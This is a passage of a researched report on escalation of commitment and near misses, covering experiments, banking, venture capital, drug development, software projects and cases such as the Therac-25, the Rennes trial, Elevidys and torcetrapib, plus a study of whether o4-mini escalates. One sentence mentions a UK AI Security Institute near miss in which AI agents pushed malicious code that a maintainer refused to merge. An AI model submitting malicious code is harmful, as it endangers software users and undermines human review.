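Experiments on near misses are closer to normalization of deviance than to escalation of commitment, since participants need not have made any earlier investment or decision. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the scenario. People rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and differently after the failure.

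Chance helped avert the failure, so the manager deserved little credit for avoiding it. If an organization promotes people on such ratings, it will promote some who took bad risks and were lucky. Those managers will also have sincere reasons to think their judgment is good. NASA staff responded in this way, so the result does not depend on students who know nothing about spaceflight.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested how a near miss affects the next decision. All participants saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option because the danger felt smaller to them, not because they had calculated a lower probability.

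Surviving a danger is evidence that the danger is small, but usually not very strong evidence. Suppose engineers think the chance of failure on each run is equally likely to be 5 percent or 15 percent, which averages 10 percent. After three runs without a failure, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises from 50 to 58 percent, and the average risk falls to 9.2 percent. Someone who would have refused a 10 percent risk should rarely accept one of 9.2 percent. If the engineers saw the equipment fail on one of those runs and only the weather prevented a disaster, they should raise their estimate.

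If a safeguard prevented the harm, however, an organization can reasonably become more confident in that safeguard, though not in the part that failed before it. In the UK AI Security Institute's near miss, for example, the maintainer's refusal to merge the malicious code was a reason to trust the maintainer's review more, but not to expect the agents to behave better next time.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin then studied how people interpret near misses. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) reproduces a summary of the work. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazardous situation and took more risk, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened reversed this effect and led people to take more precautions. The experiments used several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil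 drilling.

AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for safety professionals, says research has unequivocally found that near misses are much more likely to reassure people than alarm them. That fairly describes the usual reaction, but the later experiments show that it can be changed. In the drone example, the engineer could write that the drone drifted forty meters and landed safely in an empty field, or that it drifted forty meters without control and would have come down on a road if the wind had been from the west. Both reports can be accurate, but a manager who reads the first may be more willing to fly the next day.

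The experiments do not show how long this reassurance lasts, or what happens after many near misses. They give some support to Vaughan's view that people can take a growing risk in good faith. Participants in the second experiment had no career to protect or earlier choice to defend, but they still felt safer after reading about a near miss.

### Whether language models escalate

AI developers increasingly use language models to help make research decisions, including which experiments to continue. If the models have learned human habits from human writing, they might also persist with a failing approach. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for this. In the test, a model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then rates how likely it would be to change the decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other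 to someone else, so greater reluctance to change "its own" decision would indicate escalation.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. In 2,000 trials, the model did not escalate. After bad results, it gave a division it had chosen itself an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, compared with about $13.0 million from Staw's students. When someone else had chosen the division, it gave $5.18 million after bad results. After good results, it gave over $14 million in both cases. The model might have reasoned well about the figures or simply followed the latest trend. It might also have recognized a famous exercise, which kept its original dates of 1967 and 1972.

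The second study, also of 2,000 trials, made the model an adviser to a vice president. It is weak evidence that the model resists escalation. The model never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division, but it supported a plan to move money away from that division in only 12.6 percent of cases. When the division was doing well, the model supported continuing to invest in it in 5.6 percent of cases and moving money away in 85.8 percent. If these figures measure agreement with the vice president, as Barkett and colleagues describe them, the model gave doubtful advice in three of the four conditions.

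In every trial of the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results and then divided the money. When one had the final decision and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2 percent). When they had to decide together as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 (99.2 percent). This suggests that in teams of agents, a second model meant to catch bad decisions may strengthen them instead.

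That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The published table gives the average share for Consumer Products as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other. Because the groups were almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73, but the table gives 0.487. The two condition averages are identical to the escalation rates, so someone may have copied them into the wrong column. The rates could still be correct. Even if they are, the study can't show which aspect of equality caused the difference, because it did not test equals who had inherited the decision or who had received good news.

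The fourth study put the model under heavy pressure. It played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, feared losing the job, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college education. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget, and in 97 percent of trials it gave at least 60 percent.

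This shows that a prompt can produce escalation in a model that otherwise avoids it, but the reason is unclear. The executive would personally gain if the division recovered, so the model may have been playing a self-interested character competently, much like the manager in the 1989 reputation model. Barkett and colleagues compared the allocations with an even split, but did not run the same decision without the stock options and the divorce, or with an executive who had just arrived.

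## Statistical studies of lenders, investors and product developers

When a new bank executive takes over bad loans that a predecessor approved, the situation resembles Staw's experiment, except that banks don't replace executives at random. Other studies of real decisions have the same problem, because an investor who keeps funding a weak company may also have more money, closer partners or better information than one who stops.

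### New executives and old loans

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years and judged each bank's commitment to its problem loans from its accounts. A bank that doubts a loan can set aside money for the expected loss (a provision) and can later write the loan off. A provision lowers profit at once, so an executive who approved the loan has a reason to delay making one.

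Turnover among senior managers predicted both provisions and write-offs, as the self-justification theory implies. Staw and colleagues also checked whether the bad loans had caused the turnover, and found that provisions and write-offs did not predict later departures.

That check doesn't rule out the possibility that a board sees trouble before it reaches the accounts and hires someone to clean up. A new executive also has a personal motive to write off loans early, because early losses look like the predecessor's fault and make later years look better. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, add that a new chief executive can't easily see what risks a bank is carrying, and so may change its policies as a precaution. Any of these explanations would lead new executives to write off more loans, perhaps too many.

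Sarkar and colleagues studied a group of Indian banks whose chief executives leave at a fixed retirement age, so their departures can't be a response to the loans. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) relies on the same rule, which led 11 of India's 27 government-controlled banks to change chief executive during the global financial crisis. This design removes the effect of the board choosing when to replace a chief executive, but it doesn't account for the new chief executive's wish to blame the predecessor.

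Recognizing a loss is also different from refusing to lend more, since a new executive could write off half of a loan and still lend the borrower more. Some persistence has little to do with who approved the loan. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* studied small Texas banks from 1994 to 2002 and found that those in smaller counties escalated more than those in larger ones, even after controlling for psychological and social factors. A small-town banker may find it harder to stop lending to a familiar borrower, but may also know better which borrowers will recover.

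### Partners and spare cash

Venture capital firms invest in young companies in rounds, so they get regular chances to stop. Guler's *Throwing good money after bad?* (2007) combines a qualitative study of how these firms make decisions with data on US investments from 1989 to 2004. The firms became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had joined, although expected returns fell with each round. Guler attributes this partly to politics inside the firms and partly to pressure from co-investors and limited partners, the outsiders whose money the firms invest.

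A rival explanation is that the weakest companies have already dropped out by the later rounds. The falling returns are evidence against this, but they could also reflect lower risk, because an investor who buys into a more established company usually pays more for its shares and should expect to earn less.

Pressure from partners can also make persisting the better financial choice. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) summarizes research showing that venture capital firms that have withdrawn more often are less likely to be chosen as partners for later deals. Suppose another round costs a firm $5 million and returns $4 million on average, but pulling out would cost it $2 million in future business. The firm loses an average of $1 million by staying and $2 million by leaving, so it should stay, even though the company isn't worth funding.

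In *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler found that venture capital firms with more experience and less organizational slack (resources beyond what they need) seemed better at ending failing investments.

In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials are small and mainly test safety, Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients. Guedj and Scharfstein counted a company as early-stage if its annual revenue was $30 million or less. Most of these companies had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development.

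Early-stage companies moved 61.4 percent of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3 percent at mature companies. But tumors shrank in about 6 percent of the early-stage companies' Phase II patients, compared with 12 percent at mature companies. Most of the difference came from early-stage companies with plenty of cash.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | Early-stage, more cash |
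|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |
| Phase III entrants as a share of all Phase I drugs | 15.8% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a model. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. The company should continue if pX − I ≥ A. But a manager whose job depends on the drug also gains a private benefit, b, from continuing, and will continue if pX − I + b ≥ A. With X at $200 million, I at $25 million and A at $5 million, the company should require at least a 15 percent chance of success. If b is worth $15 million to the manager, the manager will continue with a chance as low as 7.5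 percent.

In a mature company, senior managers can move money to another drug, so no single drug matters as much to them. An early-stage company without cash has to persuade outside investors to pay for the trial, which limits what its managers can do. Guedj and Scharfstein note that over-optimism could also explain their results, so the results can't show whether managers were protecting their jobs or sincerely believed in their drugs.

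Guedj and Scharfstein cite an estimate that a Phase II trial at a large drug company cost $23.5 million on average. At that price, the cash-rich companies would have spent about $730 million on Phase II trials and advanced one drug to Phase III. Mature companies would have spent about $67 million for each drug they advanced.

Guedj and Scharfstein tested whether early-stage companies were pursuing riskier drugs with larger potential payoffs. They found that these companies' drugs were about as novel as those of mature companies, and that allowing for market size made little difference. The drugs that early-stage companies launched also sold less, averaging $108.4 million in the third year compared with $204.3 million for mature companies, though early-stage companies accounted for only seven launches.

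The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the model. A lower bar for entering Phase II lets in more drugs that fail, but it doesn't keep out any that would succeed. If the cash-rich companies had started with equally good drugs, the share reaching Phase III should have been at least as large as at other companies, but it was far smaller. They probably had worse drugs to begin with, or ran their trials less well. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that companies may raise more money when investors value the industry highly, so some weak companies may have built up cash during a boom. Cash would then be partly a sign of weak drugs and only partly a cause of persistence.

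Comparing projects within the same company avoids some of these problems. Guedj's 2005 doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, covers 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies. The large companies were developing 447 of these under contract with the smaller companies that had discovered them. They continued these contract projects more often than their own, yet the contract projects were less likely to succeed. Guedj hypothesizes that contracts made it harder to adapt when a company's situation changed.

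Managers' pay also affects which projects go forward. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, found that after companies tied managers' pay to the progress of drug projects, the managers moved more of their companies' own drugs into clinical trials, including less promising ones. Companies might tie pay to progress because they have already decided to expand, but that alone would not explain why the extra drugs were worse than they needed to be.

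### How often software projects run on

None of these studies estimates how common escalation is. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) estimated this in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, using 579 replies to a survey of 2,231 American information-systems auditors. They counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources after the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected. The more experienced auditors classed 38 percent of their last five projects as escalated, and 30 percent of all the projects they had worked on. Escalation lasted 21 months on average.

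One of Keil and colleagues' examples is California's child-support system. The state signed a $75.5 million contract in 1992, with completion due in September 1995. It canceled the project in November 1997 after spending $100 million directly, and estimates of the final cost reached $345 million.

The 30 to 40 percent range is best read as how often auditors disagreed, in hindsight, with a decision to continue. Their judgment was informed but fallible, since organizations successfully completed 23 percent of the escalated projects. Auditors may also see a disproportionate number of troubled projects, though Keil and colleagues point out that companies with auditors may manage projects better than most.

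The survey also compared four theories of escalation. Some auditors described an escalated project and others described one that ran smoothly, and all answered the same questions about the main decision-maker. Keil and colleagues then built a statistical model for each theory and tested it on 80 projects they had set aside. The odds ratio in the table shows how many times higher the odds of escalation were when a given sign was present.

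| Theory | Strongest sign in the model | Odds ratio | Escalated projects classified correctly | Smooth projects classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would make the decision-maker look bad | 3.6 | 87% | 43% |
| Prospect theory | Past spending given as a reason to continue | 4.2 | 83% | 38% |
| Agency theory (managers' interests differ from owners') | Bad news hidden or softened for superiors | 7.3 | 68% | 60% |
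| Approach avoidance (the pull of a goal grows as it gets closer) | "We have come too far to quit now" | 21.3 | 72% | 81% |

The approach avoidance model was the best at recognizing both projects that had escalated and projects that had not. Its overall accuracy was 75 percent, only slightly better than always guessing "escalated", because about 73 percent of the projects in the survey had escalated.

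The comparison group is a more serious problem. The smooth projects had gone so well that the auditors never thought of stopping them. People have little reason to say "we have come too far to quit" about such projects, so this sign may mainly show that a project is in trouble. To find out why organizations continue with troubled projects, Keil and colleagues would have needed to compare troubled projects that continued with troubled projects that someone stopped in time.

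They warn against treating the results as proof that one theory is better than another. Auditors can hear a manager say that the project is nearly finished, but they can't observe a private need to justify an old decision. Keil and colleagues also describe a "90% complete" syndrome in software projects, in which estimates of progress rise steadily to 90 percent and then hardly move. A manager who continues because of such an estimate may simply be misinformed.

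### What companies do after a failure

Companies may persist after a failure because they have learned where the problem lies. In *Change and persistence with failed technological innovation*, Maslach (2016) studied how medical-device companies chose their next innovations after a failure. Companies changed course when a novel device failed but persisted when an incremental one did. Maslach argues that this can be rational because the cause of an incremental failure is easier to identify. For example, if a company changes only the battery in an established device and the new version fails, it has a better idea where to look than if every part were new.

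Ordinary escalation could produce the same pattern. A company that makes small improvements to a device usually has customers, factories and a reputation tied to it. These give it reasons to persist whether or not it understands the failure. Later failure rates could help distinguish escalation from learning, because if the company has learned something, its next incremental devices should fail less often.

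In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) asked how long the lesson from a failure lasts. They developed their theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on the companies that introduced drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies, or 33 percent, had a serious error in that period. An error could be a drug's withdrawal for safety reasons, the FDA's refusal to approve a drug, or a new boxed warning on a label.

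After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The shift weakened over time, and the return of other priorities led to new errors. The reasons UT Austin News gives for this forgetting include staff turnover, complacency after a quiet period, pressure from investors and new leadership.

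However, patents and trials are indirect measures of attention. A company whose drug the FDA has rejected may need more trials to save it, and a company that has lost a product may have less to spend on research. Testing could therefore rise and fall without any change in how much managers cared about safety. Some decline is also reasonable once a company has fixed the cause of an error, but the decline is worrying because it is linked to later errors.

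Other work supports the first half of the cycle. *Failures and Innovation*, by Ball, Macher and Stern, used 13 years of FDA data on medical devices to study how recalls affect new product submissions. The conference version of the work by Stern and co-authors reports that a company's own recalls slow its innovation. But a slower pace doesn't show that the next product is safer. *Driven to Distraction* describes the evidence on whether organizations learn from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting.

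### Whether the decision-maker matters more than the warning

Guedj and Scharfstein come closest to directly comparing how company type and trial results affect the decision to advance a drug. A drug was about 16 percentage points more likely to enter Phase II if its developer was an early-stage company. It was about 10 points more likely to do so if tumors shrank in 10 percent of Phase I patients rather than in none, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Company type therefore predicted the decision more reliably than the trial result did.

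Managers may still have considered the evidence. Phase I trials mainly test safety, so a poor tumor response is only a weak warning that the drug may not work. Managers also knew more about each drug than the response and toxicity rates that Guedj and Scharfstein could collect. A company's revenue is easy to measure, but a poorly measured warning will appear to matter less than it does.

The decision-maker probably matters most when the warning is ambiguous. Guler (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, found that a venture capital firm's experience and distance from a company helped explain how it treated unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones. Guler suggests that signs of failure are harder to interpret than signs of progress. This fits Bowen's experiment, in which students pulled out when the bad results were clear. The drug companies in Haunschild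 and colleagues' study also changed course after errors too serious to miss.

*The When and Why of Abandonment* examines three changes in the technology of coronary stents, the small tubes that keep heart arteries open, using records of about two million patients in Florida hospitals. It separates cases in which a better technology appeared from cases in which new information cast doubt on the old one, and it finds that hospitals with different missions and incentives responded differently. Medical findings reach all hospitals at about the same time, so differences in the published evidence can't easily explain why one hospital gave up a stent before another.

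In the studies of venture capital and cancer drugs, spare money was associated with worse decisions about stopping, but the money was not assigned at random, so the effect of funding is hard to separate from the quality of the project. The evidence justifies asking who is paying for the next stage and whether that person can refuse, but it does not show that taking cash away from a program would improve its decisions. A program short of money might cut spending on safety tests first.

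Replacing the decision-maker can also have opposite effects. New bank executives recognized more of their predecessors' losses, but UT Austin News lists new leadership among the reasons companies forget a serious error. Both effects are plausible because a newcomer lacks the founder's attachment to the project and memory of what went wrong. A company that replaces a project's leader after a warning incident therefore needs another way to preserve that memory.

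### The projects that nobody finished

When a company drops a drug, it rarely finds out whether the drug would have worked, so it is hard to tell whether the company is good at choosing which drugs to drop or just cautious. Suppose two companies each have 100 drugs, 20 of which would work. The cautious company advances 40 drugs, including 14 that work, so 35 percent of its trials succeed. The eager company advances 75, including 18 that work, so 24 percent succeed.

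Judged by success rates, the eager company has an escalation problem, but it also found four more working drugs than the cautious company by running 35 more trials. At $23.5 million a trial, each extra drug cost about $206 million. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the drugs are worth. The cautious company's results don't include the six working drugs it dropped.

Keil and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in software. An organization that cancels every project showing signs of escalation will also cancel some good ones, perhaps without realizing it. Its records will contain very few runaway projects and no evidence of what the good projects would have achieved.

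Companies also sometimes stop projects for reasons other than the technology. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which covers more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, points out that companies choose compounds partly by how profitable they expect the market to be. Its statistical model therefore includes the choice of which compounds to advance. The model can correct for selection only if its assumptions about how companies choose are right.

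Bank loans are a partial exception, because a borrower can still repay a loan after the bank has written it off. Comparing repayments on loans written off by new and long-serving executives would help to show whether the new executives were judging the losses more accurately or just removing old loans from the books. A similar test is sometimes possible with drugs, when one company abandons a compound and another buys it and continues the trials.

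## Drug and medical-device programs after early signs of harm

Inquiries into medical accidents can provide some of the evidence about managers' beliefs that is missing from figures on loans and drug pipelines. Three of the four cases below drew scrutiny only after patients were harmed. In the fourth, Pfizer had spent nearly $1 billion on a heart drug but abandoned it within about a day of a warning from the trial's monitors.

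### The Therac-25 and a repair that went too far

The Therac-25 treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

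X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, because a metal filter absorbed most of it. The filter sat on a turntable, and if the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits to prevent this. AECL relied mainly on software in the Therac-25, and its first safety analysis of the machine excluded programming errors.

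The first accident happened in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical dose is about 200. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have produced an unspread beam, and its engineers told him three days later that it could not. Seven weeks after the accident, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped and displayed "no dose." The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice, and repeated this after each stop until the machine had run five times. The patient had a severe radiation injury to her hip.

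AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position, changed how the computer read them, and told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude." Yet it admitted to the FDA, the American regulator, that it could not be sure of the cause.

An improvement of five orders of magnitude cuts a risk to one hundred-thousandth of what it was. To claim this for the whole machine, the engineers would have had to be at least 99.999 percent sure that the switch was the only cause. If they were 90 percent sure, there was a 10 percent chance that the danger remained unchanged, so the expected risk was still at least a tenth of its old level. The figure may have been a fair estimate for the switches, but hospitals took it to apply to the whole machine.

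In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to go further by making the Therac-25 shut down fully after a dose fault, so that the operator could no longer continue by pressing one key, and by adding an independent device to check the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times the operator could continue this way from five to three and did not install the device.

The claim about the repair also affected how people interpreted the next warning. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. The hospital staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad. AECL told them in writing that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later said the staff had not suspected the machine because AECL had told them how much safer it now was.

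In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray and corrected it to "e" for electron so quickly that part of the software missed the change. The patient received an overdose, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54," which the manual did not explain. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message, and they suggested an electrical problem. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they also told him that they knew of no other overdoses. An outside firm found no electrical fault, so the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and a second man received an overdose; both men died.

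Hager then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL reproduced the malfunction only after he explained that the typing had to be fast.

Each hospital could take its own machine out of service but knew only about its own patients. By the end of January 1986, staff at three hospitals had contacted AECL about possible overdoses, and AECL was best placed to connect the three reports. American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department.

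On May 2, 1986, the FDA declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective, but hospitals kept using it with one editing key disabled while its manufacturer, AECL, drafted a plan of corrections. In January 1987, a different fault gave a second patient in Yakima an overdose, which was fatal. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip its check of the turntable. The American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment only after this overdose. The final plan included an independent turntable sensor that a consultant had recommended in September 1985.

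AECL fixed one suspected cause after another, like the team that resets its estimate after every repair. It would have been more useful to ask why a single software error could injure anyone. The Therac-20 contained the same error that caused the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses whenever a new class of students used the machine and made unusual typing mistakes, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

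Operators also showed signs of treating malfunctions as normal. A therapist at one clinic said that about 40 dose-rate malfunctions occurred on some days. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

It's harder to know what AECL's managers believed, because Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information about the company's management and had to infer much of it from correspondence. FDA investigators noted that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, which fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy. But that concept doesn't easily explain why AECL told Hager that there had been no other overdoses, since the company had recalled the machines after the Hamilton accident only months earlier.

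### Rennes: the next day's dose

In 2015 the Portuguese drug company Bial hired Biotrial, a research firm in Rennes, France, to run the first human trial of a new compound, BIA 10-2474. According to BioWorld, 90 of a planned 128 volunteers had enrolled since July. Pink Sheet's *French Trial Tragedy* reports that the first serious reaction came after the daily dose rose from 20 to 50 milligrams, on the fifth day at the higher dose.

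On January 10, 2016, one volunteer went to the hospital with neurological symptoms. Biotrial gave the drug to the others on January 11. The first volunteer died, and five more people needed hospital treatment. IGAS, the French government's social affairs inspectorate, opened an inquiry on January 15. *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (Medical Xpress, 2016) describes an early finding that Biotrial had not kept itself sufficiently informed about the first volunteer's condition. According to *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2016), the final report also faulted Biotrial over the volunteers' consent and found that the two companies did not tell the French authorities about the case until January 14.

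On the evening of January 10, nobody could be certain that the drug was responsible, because healthy people occasionally fall ill by coincidence, but Biotrial did not need certainty to withhold the next dose. The volunteers were healthy and had nothing to gain medically from it, so waiting would mainly have meant a delay or a spoiled set of measurements. If harming a volunteer is a thousand times as bad as losing those measurements, the limit on the acceptable probability of harm, B/(B + L), is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. When a healthy person develops neurological symptoms after days on a new drug, the estimated probability that the drug is causing harm should rise far above that limit.

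The earlier volunteers had tolerated 20 milligrams a day, but that was also weak evidence that five days at 50 milligrams a day would be safe.

For a second French inquiry, the medicines agency set up an expert committee to analyze how the drug could have been toxic, as ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* sets out. The committee thought the molecule was most likely poisonous. The report's lead author, Bernard Bégaud, told reporters that the companies generally seemed to have followed the rules, even if they had neglected "common sense," as Medical Xpress (2016) reported. He added that the compound was no more effective than several related ones that companies had already abandoned. Bial welcomed the report because it identified no failure to comply with rules and guidelines.

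Bial's answer may be accurate, but it does little to justify the January 11 dose. A rule can require staff to report a serious reaction within a certain time and still leave the next dose to their judgment. If nobody asks whether that dose should go ahead, it is given on schedule. A simple stopping rule would have made a pause the default: after any unexplained hospital admission, nobody receives another dose until a doctor has found out what is wrong with the patient.

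### Elevidys: a refusal, then a pause

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys muscle. Patients receive it once, by infusion, and a harmless virus carries the new gene into their cells. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had full FDA approval to treat patients aged four and over who could walk. Approval for those who couldn't walk depended on a further trial.

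By July 2025, three people treated with Sarepta's gene therapies had died of acute liver failure. Two were young Duchenne patients who could not walk, and the third was an adult in a trial for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). On July 18, the FDA announced that it had halted Sarepta's limb-girdle trials and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, but Sarepta refused to stop them.

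Sarepta's reason was that its data showed no new or changed safety signal in patients who could walk. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025) adds that the adult had received a different product, made by a different process and given at a different dose. The FDA was concerned because all three people had received the same type of carrier virus.

Three days later, on July 21, the company reversed its decision. Sarepta (2025) told patients' families in a letter that it would pause all American shipments to give it time to respond to the FDA and update the label. Beaney (2025), in *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*, quotes chief executive Doug Ingram on the importance of a "positive working relationship" with the agency. Neither explanation refers to new evidence about the liver. The company seems to have changed its position because continuing to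 refuse would have had worse consequences.

The pause was short for patients who could walk. Their shipments had resumed by July 30 on the FDA's recommendation, after investigators concluded that the therapy had not caused the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. Shipments for other patients remained on hold, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). In November the FDA approved a label that limits Elevidys to patients who can walk and carries the agency's most prominent type of warning, for liver injury.

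The later decisions partly support Sarepta, since the FDA eventually allowed treatment for the group the company had wanted to keep treating. A halt also harms those patients, because their disease gets worse while they wait. But this does not show that refusing a halt was right on July 18. The lack of a signal in patients who could walk did not establish that their risk was small. As with the drone company's clean flights, ruling out a risk of 1 in 200 would take about 600 patients without a death. Nobody can withdraw the therapy once a patient has received it, whereas a pause of a week or two is easy to reverse.

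The FDA required Sarepta to follow 200 treated patients for at least a year, with regular liver tests. If the therapy kills one patient in 500, a study of this size has only a 33 percent chance of including at least one such death (1 − (1 − 1/500)^200). It should be much better at measuring milder liver damage, which is more common and could show which patients are in danger.

The dispute also shows how stop authority, the recognized power to halt work and decide when it restarts, can weaken after a product reaches the market. The FDA placed the trials on hold itself, but for the approved drug, it first asked the company to stop sales. Ingram announced in February 2026 that he would retire, and *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that Michael Severino replaced him in July. The company had lost most of its market value in two years,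 though growing competition makes it hard to tell how much of that was due to the safety problems.

### Torcetrapib and the people who saw the data

Pfizer had been developing torcetrapib since the early 1990s to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and hoped to win approval in 2007. On Thursday, November 30, 2006, chief executive Jeffrey Kindler told investors that the drug could be among the most important developments in heart disease in decades. Pfizer ended the program by that Saturday night, and *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) recounts the events almost hour by hour.

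The decision began with a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts that reviews a trial while it is running. In many large trials, a computer randomly assigns patients to the new treatment or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know which one they are getting. A statistician who works separately from the company uses the treatment assignments to prepare tables of deaths and other events in each group. The committee may discuss recruitment and data quality with the company in an open session, then meets in a closed session where it can compare the two groups.

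The monitoring committee usually only recommends whether the trial should continue, change or stop. The company decides, often after hearing from a steering committee of doctors who oversee the research. The monitoring committee's members should not be investigators in the trial or own shares in the company, and the company should pay them no more than ordinary consulting rates. Trials have not always met this standard. The chair of the committee for one important trial of Vioxx, a painkiller Merck later withdrew because of heart attacks and strokes, had a nontrivial financial interest.

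Torcetrapib's main trial, ILLUMINATE, had about 15,000 patients. Half took the drug with Lipitor, an established cholesterol medicine, and half took Lipitor alone. A committee reviewed the results every month. On Friday evening, December 1, it recommended stopping the trial because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer's chief scientist learned of the recommendation at seven on Saturday morning. Senior executives were on a conference call by eight and decided to stop the trial less than three hours later. Pfizer announced the same day that it was ending all its torcetrapib trials.

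Until that Saturday, no one at Pfizer had seen the results by group, and a month earlier the committee had found no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Kindler could therefore praise the drug sincerely on Thursday while evidence against it was building up in the trial. This is a drawback of secrecy, but secrecy also kept anyone with a stake in torcetrapib from studying the growing difference between the groups for months and finding reasons to accept it.

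Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) report in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* that after a year torcetrapib had raised good cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered bad cholesterol by 25 percent. Pfizer had designed the drug to make these improvements, so the laboratory results would have been encouraging. But the drug also raised the risk of death by an estimated 58 percent, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 119 percent.

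An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the excess deaths on torcetrapib. About 11 in every 1,000 patients taking it had died, compared with about 7 in 1,000 in the other group. Berenson writes that 100 hospitals and clinics were running the trial, so the average site had seen only one or two deaths across both groups. The patients had heart disease or diabetes, and some would have died anyway.

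The one earlier warning was that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, a serious side effect in a heart drug. Pfizer's decision to go ahead with the large trial was defensible, because doctors could not tell without one whether the better cholesterol would outweigh the higher blood pressure. This kind of test is worth paying for, and Pfizer acted on the results.

Pfizer stopped despite sunk costs and a public promise, both of which should have encouraged escalation. That doesn't prove that the committee caused the decision. The evidence was unusually clear, as it was for the students who pulled out in Bowen's experiment, and Pfizer would have found it very hard to defend giving patients the drug after its own monitors had advised against it. But the committee largely created both conditions by comparing the groups every month and delivering its conclusion in a form that executives could not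 easily reinterpret.

### How often to look, and when to stop

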